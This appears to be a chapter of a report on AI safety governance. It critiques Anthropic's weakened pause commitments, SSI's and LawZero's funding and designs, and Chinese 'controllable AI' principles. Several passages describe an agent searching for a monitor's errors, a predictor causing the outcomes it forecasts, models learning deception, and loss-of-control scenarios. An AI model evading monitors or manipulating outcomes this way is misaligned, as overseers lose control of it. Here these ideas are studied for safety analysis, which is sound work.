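Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of rules that required certain safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) arranged these rules in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A model would meet the second condition if it succeeded on half of a list of test tasks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

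Anthropic had to have safeguards against theft in place before it trained a model past the threshold. It also needed safeguards against misuse by users before it deployed the model, even inside the company.

Anthropic also planned a margin so that its tests would not come too late. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at 100 units, a sixfold margin, and promised to test again after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model tested at 99 units would trigger no warning and would be tested again at 396, which still left room to stop before 600.

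If a test gave a warning, Anthropic was to proceed as follows:

1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and continue.
4. If the model really was close to the threshold, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place.
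5. If the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down the model's weights at once and consider deleting them.

Anthropic did not follow all of this exactly. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). It then dropped the numerical margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. The delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both failures. Dropping the margin matters more, because the margin was meant to ensure that a pause would come in time.

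By May 2025 the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold, or else treat it as if it had crossed. Anthropic used this rule the same month, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that any model needed them. It didn't have to pause because the safeguards were ready. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from giving many people access. That may well be right, but a company that can rewrite a standard shortly before it has to meet it is in effect judging itself. Mowshowitz complains more generally that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

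### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety rules. That autumn, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

Anthropic took the promise seriously at first. It committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. In a footnote, it also rejected the excuse that competitors' models were dangerous anyway. The fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", Anthropic wrote, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom.

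The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it might soon cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would not have counted as such an emergency.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for the most dangerous models are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update.

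Anthropic had already partly weakened its promise in a footnote to the May 2025 version. The footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add only a little to the risk. Anthropic had rejected a similar excuse in 2023.

| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
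| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures that are as good, or else withdraw the model and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic may count its rival's risk in deciding whether to go ahead |
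| Nobody is sure how dangerous the model is | Pause and investigate | Treat it as dangerous | Two executives judge the evidence |

The conditions about competitors are in an appendix. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control, and will delay development and release as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Separately, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

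Anthropic must therefore wait if no competitor is close behind it or if every close competitor is careful, but not if a careless one is close. People who fear a race worry most about that last case, which is also the most likely one, since several companies release new models every few months. Anthropic does not define "soon" or a "significant lead", and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Because the first condition requires *clear* evidence of a lead, Anthropic may continue when it is unsure about its competitors, whereas the May 2025 rule required it to add safeguards when it was unsure about its own model.

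Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could make a strong argument that a superintelligent Claude was under control. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to wait for a plan if it were clearly ahead, but could build the system without one if a careless rival were six months behind.

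The term "highly capable" also matters, because the duty to delay begins at that level. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that its latest model could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It keeps a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year, although a separate rule covers less capable models that might sabotage the company's work.

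In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made this threshold harder to reach. If AI tools made research three times as fast while chip shortages and harder problems slowed it to a third, overall progress would be no faster than before, so the model would not count as highly capable. Anthropic argues that progress would then probably continue at the same rate, not accelerate. That is reasonable if speed is the only danger. But AI would be doing most of the research that people used to do, and people could lose track of how the next model worked even if it arrived on schedule.

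After readers raised questions about version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought that was right. It now says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. But any company can pause without a policy that says so, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a pause it has only promised to consider.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the change was that the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models now pass most quick tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies are finished, more powerful models are available.

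Anthropic had also expected that by the time models became really dangerous, governments would be requiring safeguards from everyone. Instead, it says, US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards at the higher levels may also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

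These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic more bluntly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The first reason, vague thresholds, is a good argument for changing the tests, but it does little to justify dropping the promise to pause. A company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. A better argument is that some safeguards are impossible, since a promise nobody can keep will not last. But Anthropic had foreseen this problem in its original policy, where it wrote that the higher levels might need research breakthroughs and that it would wait for them.

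The argument about competition is the strongest, but it has a weakness. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 27%. Anthropic could reply that the other three might then take more risks, which would cancel some or all of that reduction. But the others can reason the same way, and if all four do, the chance stays at 34%. A policy that lets each company discount its own share of the risk requires someone else to deal with the total, and Anthropic itself says that governments have been slow to do this.

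Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thinks AI companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He wants them simply to slow down. Stuart Russell goes further and says that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This seems unfair to Anthropic, which has to publish its reasons for thinking that a model's benefits justify its risks, although the company itself writes those reasons and decides whether they are good enough.

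Anthropic's defenders can say that it changed the promise openly, before it mattered, instead of breaking it under pressure later. That is better than breaking it secretly. But people make promises like this because they expect to be tempted later, and Anthropic gave this one up as the temptation grew.

The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, though it calls these goals public targets and not hard commitments. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that outside researchers would need, at least one independent expert must review the full version and publish an opinion. These measures give the public more information about the risk than the 2023 policy did, but none of them obliges Anthropic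 to pause.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, together decide whether the company's safety case is good enough to go ahead. This makes it clear who can say no. But Amodei is also responsible for the company's growth, and the officer both interprets and applies the rules. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in 2024.

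The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body meant to consider more than profit, and its trustees own no Anthropic shares. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares with the right to choose some of the company's directors. The number it could choose was to grow in stages until it reached a majority of the board. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust has real power over Anthropic in the long run.

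The Trust has much less power over any particular model. It cannot halt a training run or a release on its own. Under the May 2025 policy, the two executives had to tell the board and the Trust of a decision to release a model before going ahead. Under version 3.0, they share their decision promptly after approving the Risk Report. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. This requirement is valuable because it covers the argument most open to abuse, but the executives write the case and could base it on a different argument.

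In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly. But the company only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself, so the board could have adopted version 3.0 over the trustees' objections. Nobody has reported what the trustees said about that version.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed this in 2023 but did not publish the size of the majority. It said it needed the provision as a safeguard in an untested arrangement. Shareholders would probably be most tempted to use this power just after the Trust had made a decision that cost them money. Employees and investors could also defeat directors whom the Trust had chosen, as OpenAI's employees and investors defeated its board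 over Altman's firing in 2023.

### What a pause would cost

By the company's own figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, more than $5 billion by that August and $14 billion in February 2026. The $47 billion reported for May represents a roughly 47-fold increase in 16 months. On 12 February 2026, twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing does not show that investors asked for the policy change.

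Anthropic has also made large commitments to buy computing power. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The next month it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in the United States and promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. During a pause, Anthropic would still earn money from customers using its existing models, at least at first, but it would also be paying for chips it had meant to use to train new models. With commitments this large, the 2023 promise to arrange its finances for a pause would be very hard to keep, and version 3.0 does not repeat it.

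Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company intends to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every serious risk before a share sale, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic is unusually candid, though it is still remarkable in a document meant to sell shares. After the sale, Anthropic would have many more owners who expect growth. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, but that legal form does not require directors to put safety first.

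Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses. In April 2026 it limited its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations because of its hacking ability, and the Pentagon banned Anthropic's technology after a disagreement about AI safety, according to NDTV. Version 3.0 contains no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic apparently restricted Mythos at its own discretion. Its executives can still be cautious when no rule requires it, but the public then depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge, now or in future. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic released new models the same month.

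### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 allows a rough comparison. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute published these among the results:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
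| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very advanced AI, was the industry's weakest area. Anthropic came first overall but did no better than OpenAI in this area. The reviewers acknowledged efforts such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and OpenAI's call for global institutions, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted methods that look inside a model for signs of bad intentions, since detecting a problem does not prevent it.

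They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 and to replace its descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. Anthropic would probably answer that it tried precise thresholds and could not tell when its models had crossed them. But it could restore the promise to pause without solving that problem, by returning to its earlier rule of assuming, when in doubt, that a model has crossed the threshold.

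The institute that publishes the Index campaigns for strong action against AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the Index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including Russell, are known for worrying about advanced AI. Russell's centre at Berkeley has also received a grant from the institute. A panel with different views might have given higher marks for existential safety, and perhaps lower marks to companies that talk about catastrophe but also sell to armies.

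The grades are also less exact than they look. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded every area and the areas counted equally, one reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher in one area would probably have raised its overall grade to a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

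The Index relies heavily on what companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and only five companies answered the institute's questionnaire; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A secretive company could therefore be safer than its grade suggests, although outsiders would have no good reason to assume so. The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

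Mistral, a French company that came last, objects that the Index penalises its way of working. It publishes its models' weights so that customers can adapt them and add their own safety controls, and it argues that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone. Open weights do make independent scrutiny much easier, but they have a serious drawback for control. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot withdraw it or make them install a correction, so any decision to hold it back has to come before release.

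## Safe Superintelligence and LawZero: laboratories without products to sell

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to protect safety work inside businesses that need sales, while Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio each tried to build a laboratory that doesn't need them. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI and the company dissolved his Superalignment team. Bengio, whose work underlies much of modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero a year later. Neither laboratory has customers to lose, but both still need outside funding.

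### One goal and no product cycle

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The one-page plan on SSI's website describes a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only product will be a safe superintelligence, with a business model that insulates its work from "short-term commercial pressures". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

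This plan removes some temptations. SSI's managers never have to choose between giving chips to customers and giving them to safety research, whereas Superalignment seems to have been repeatedly denied chips in such choices. They also have no launch date to meet. But on the same page, SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while safety stays ahead, and it gives no way to measure whether safety is ahead. Anthropic did write down its thresholds, though it later found that it could not measure them.

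Sutskever has since become less sure about the straight shot. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time and the public benefits from seeing powerful AI at work. Even under the original plan, he said, the release would be gradual. He was right to reconsider, because a company that releases nothing until it has a superintelligence learns nothing from public use of weaker systems, so outsiders could be unable to correct the first system they see.

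He also described the eventual product as a very fast learner, more like a bright teenager than a finished expert, that would learn its jobs after release. This again raises Matthias's problem of the machine with no operating manual. Tests before release would measure how well the system learns, but would be much less useful for predicting how it would behave after a year of working in a bank.

### Investors who expect a return

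SSI opened as a "commercial enterprise" (Fortune, 2024), and investors have valued it highly even though it has no revenue. The investment figures below come from press reports, including those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026).

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | About 10 |
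| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | About 20 |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not announced | More than 50 |

The 2025 valuation worked out to about $1.6 billion per employee. Meta tried to buy the company that year, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta, the only person at SSI to do so by Sutskever's account, and Sutskever became chief executive. His refusal is the best evidence that SSI can resist money, since a sale would have made its owners rich without a product, but it also shows how much that resistance depends on him.

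SSI's investors may be restoring the pressure it was meant to escape. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but cited no source. Investors did raise expectations in public. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, then announced that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but he did not name its maker. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 connected the two remarks in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

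FutureSearch was more sceptical that August, giving SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026. No launch had become public by late November.

Investors in SSI don't need it to sell anything soon, because they can profit if later investors pay more for the shares. But they do need good news to attract those later investors, and most venture funds have to return money to their own backers within about ten years. SSI therefore faces pressure less often than OpenAI does, but the pressure may be strongest when SSI has a powerful system and has to decide whether to wait. The phrase "short-term commercial pressures" is accurate, but SSI has not said what protects it from long-term ones.

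### Checking a laboratory that publishes nothing

According to 机器之心, SSI published no research in its first two years. This is an extreme case, but new laboratories commonly release little. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories, of which fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code.

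One outsider, Nvidia, has seen some of SSI's closely guarded research. In their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the two companies said that Nvidia invested after "rare access" to this research, and that the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was reasonably sure that the work was leading somewhere. That may be true, but the investment is evidence that the research might produce a capable system, not that people could control it. Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of the investment on them.

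SSI has a respectable reason to keep dangerous methods secret, but that reason does not cover the name of the person who can stop a training run or the results of a safety test. SSI's website gives neither, and existing rules do little to make the company disclose them. California requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that sells nothing is exempt however powerful its model is. The Future of Life Institute's index does not grade SSI.

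If Nvidia can inspect SSI's research in confidence, a safety evaluator could too, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. SSI could also agree in advance to let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the technical details. Until SSI does something like this, outsiders have only Sutskever's considerable reputation to go on, which isn't enough to answer any of the three questions for institutions.

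### LawZero's money

LawZero has no shareholders. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio is its scientific director and co-president. In January 2026, LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its members. LawZero employs its own researchers, so a university faculty cannot freeze its hiring, as happened to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

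In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The grant is large for a safety non-profit, but it complicates LawZero's claim that its legal form insulates it from "market and government pressures", because two governments now provide most of its known funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the grant as a way of building AI "on Canadian terms", which is a national aim as well as a safety aim. Governments are unlikely to rush LawZero into releasing a consumer product, but they could lose interest after an election. They could also want a system for their own armies or industries, and the board would then have to show that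 it can refuse its largest funders.

### A system that predicts and wants nothing

Bengio's technical proposal challenges the assumption that capable systems will pursue goals, which is the first step of the argument for control. Companies usually train a model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both stages can produce unintended goals, because the model may pick up human drives from the text and may learn that flattery or deception wins approval. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

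The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. The system considers many hypotheses that could explain its data, gives more weight to those that explain it better, and averages their predictions:

P(event | data) = Σ P(hypothesis | data) × P(event | hypothesis, data),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. LawZero also trains the system to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". A model that imitates text may repeat a salesman's boast, whereas Scientist AI should treat the boast as a fact about the salesman and ask what explains it.

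This would not be enough if the system could improve its score by changing the world. Suppose people ask a predictor whether a bank will fail this month, and the chance is 30% if nobody panics. They grade it afterwards by the square of its error. If it answers 30% and nobody reacts, its average penalty is

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If the predictor gives a 99% chance of failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank certainly fails, and the penalty is only 0.01², or 0.0001. A predictor trained to minimize this penalty can learn to make accurate predictions by causing the outcomes it predicts.

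LawZero's training rewards an answer only for how well the hypotheses behind it explain the data, never for the answer's effects in the world. LawZero calls this property "consequence invariance". The system would then get no reward from the panic. Developers would have to preserve this property in later rounds of training too, when the system's earlier answers have already influenced the world that the data describe.

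If the method works, AI should be easier to control, because a system with no preferences about the future has no reason to resist being switched off. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it would not need the goal of serving its user.

It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Say an agent proposes to run a command on a company's computers. On one hypothesis, with a probability of 90%, the command clears out temporary files and has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. On the other, with a probability of 10%, it deletes customer records and has a 50% chance. The overall risk is

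0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%,

so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the command even though it is probably harmless. Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule in a 2024 paper, which judges an action by the worst hypothesis that is still plausible. Here that would give a risk of 50%.

LawZero published its main result so far, a mathematical safety case, in July 2026. LawZero argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that. This kind of argument is better than a good test record because it explains why the system should behave well in untested situations. But it applies to real systems only to the extent that their training meets the conditions. Neth's point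 about exact updating also applies, since a large neural network can only approximate such updating.

An honest monitor can also be wrong, and the agent it watches may look for its mistakes. If the monitor wrongly clears one dangerous plan in 10,000 and the agent tries 5,000 dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, assuming the monitor's errors are independent. The monitor would have raised thousands of alarms by then, so people should have stopped the agent long before, but ensuring that they do requires institutional control, which a predictor can't provide.

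### Turning a predictor into an agent

Many people doubt that a pure predictor would stay one. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act, because acting is worth more to customers and also helps a system learn. A short program can turn a predictor into a system that acts. It can repeatedly use the predictor to find which of a hundred actions is most likely to raise a company's profits, then carry out that action. The combined system pursues profit even though the predictor itself still has no goals.

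LawZero expects people to want AI that acts as well as predicts. It would handle actions in separate code that auditors can read, with a guardrail that withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. This arrangement is sensible for an owner who wants it, but a company in a hurry could copy the predictor and leave out the guardrail, or raise the risk limit from 1% to 10% because too many tasks were failing. Even a good guardrail that wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless steps would raise about ten false alarms in a task of 1,000 steps.

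The research could still be useful despite this objection. Companies already sell agents whose aims nobody fully understands, whereas an agent built around an honest predictor would have its goal written in code that people could inspect and change. Although Bengio's design gives careless companies no reason to use it, it could make careful ones safer.

### What a laboratory without products gives up

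The obvious drawback of having no products to sell is having less money. LawZero's government grant is worth a little over 200 million US dollars, about what Google spent on compute for one model in 2023. Anthropic raised well over a hundred times as much in February 2026 alone. Sutskever told Patel that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the big companies use much of their compute to serve customers and much of their research effort on product features. He had a point, but eight months later he took money from Nvidia to get ten times more computing power. A laboratory that earns nothing has to ask its funders for more money whenever its research needs a larger computer.

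LawZero may need fewer resources, because a guardrail does not have to write code or run a business and so could perhaps be smaller than the agents it monitors. But then a weaker system would have to judge a stronger one. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels recovered only part of the gap between the weaker model's performance and their own full performance.

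A laboratory without users also sees fewer failures. Much of the evidence that models cheat came from people who had given them real work, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents running in large numbers. LawZero can study other companies' failures only when those companies choose to disclose them. It would learn far more if one of those companies installed LawZero's guardrail on working agents and shared the results.

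A laboratory without products also has little influence over what other companies release. OpenAI and Google had a commercial reason to pay attention when Anthropic published its safety rules, because they were competing with it for customers and staff. SSI's patience doesn't cost other companies any sales. LawZero's guardrail will probably spread only if it makes products more useful, as Christiano's training method did, unless insurers or regulators demand it.

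Bengio also tries to influence the companies through their employees. His October 2026 letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged their researchers to resign and admitted that he had once used motivated reasoning to continue work he loved. Having no rival product to promote makes such a letter easier to write. But these researchers have much to lose by leaving, and LawZero has no shares to offer them. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public and made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

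## China: official principles, university scientists and companies

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had set that rule for itself. Chinese developers work under rules that others write, and official bodies in China have called for "controllable" AI since 2019. But most of these official texts are only advice, and the Chinese term for "controllable" often does not mean that people can stop the machine.

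### The official texts

The first text came mainly from researchers. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, released the Beijing AI Principles. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists its partners as Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. The English version, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, calls for continuous efforts to make AI more reliable and controllable. Its clause on long-term planning encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

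Few official documents anywhere mentioned superintelligence in 2019. TechNode (2019) found the Beijing text more substantial than the principles just adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but complained that the Beijing text lacked concrete steps for implementation. The text also encouraged open platforms, so that no company could monopolise AI. Such openness conflicts with control once a model is dangerous, for the same reason that Mistral's open weights do.

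On 17 June 2019 a national expert committee issued eight principles titled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The membership list in New America's *Translation* includes Zeng, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes face-recognition software. One principle, headed "safe and controllable" (安全可控), calls for AI that people can audit, supervise and trace. Another calls for a way to hold developers and users accountable. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI rules, describes the principles as aspirational, which seems fair because they carry no penalties.

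The committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (September 2021) come closest to the off switch that Berkeley's researchers studied. They give people the right to halt an AI system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control". They also make humans ultimately responsible, so a manufacturer could not blame the machine, which Chesterman had feared would happen. Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw the norms as the first hint that concerns about frontier AI safety were reaching Chinese policy, but stressed that they were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. The right to halt a system belongs to people in general. A user can exercise it by closing her session, but it hardly helps an engineer who wants to halt the training of the next model against her manager's wishes.

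By 2025 officials were describing loss of control in more detail. That September the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control, which is close to the takeover Christiano describes. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles.

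The law has changed more slowly. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law later that year, they added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A new standard for responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

### What "controllable" covers

In the phrase 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), *anquan* means both safety and security, and *kekong* means "controllable" without specifying by whom. In 2014, for example, China's banking regulator told banks to make 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. It was worried about dependence on foreign suppliers and backdoors in the banks' systems, not about computers that might resist shutdown. It suspended the rule after foreign technology companies objected. A related phrase, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*),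 means that China can develop and run a technology without depending on other countries.

Both ideas can occur in the same piece of research. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses machines that people might be unable to control, and was written as part of a project on "self-reliant and controllable" AI. The word for "self-reliant", *zizhu*, describes China's independence in the project's title, but in the paper's abstract it describes the autonomous consciousness of a future machine, which the paper lists as a source of danger.

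TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI cover both prohibited content and dangerous model capabilities. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a rule that providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in one day. The main risks TC260 lists include content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. TC260 also tells providers to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. An inspector could easily check compliance with the suspension rule, but the quoted passage on self-replication contains no threshold or test.

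A company could therefore pass much of what Chinese regulators check under the heading of control without learning whether it could stop a system that resisted. State oversight still has some value, because a regulator that can order a service offline has a power that outsiders lack at most of the laboratories Rosenbacke and colleagues examined, even if it uses that power mainly to suppress political criticism. The order is effective only if the company is able to shut the system down.

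### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who wrote one of China's most popular machine learning textbooks, took a stronger position than any of these texts. In "On Strong AI" (关于强人工智能), an essay published by the China Computer Federation in January 2018, he used the term to mean a machine as able as a person and aware of itself, which would have no obvious reason to obey people. He argued that mainstream research had never aimed at strong AI and would not produce it automatically, and that nobody knew how to build it. Even if it were possible, he wrote, serious researchers who expected their work to succeed should not attempt it.

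He gave a similar view in a panel discussion that Zhao recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022). He said computer scientists want tools that obey and help people, so there seems to be no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey or even replace people. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed. He thought an AI that reproduced human intelligence as a whole was neither possible nor necessary, because separate algorithms could do separate jobs.

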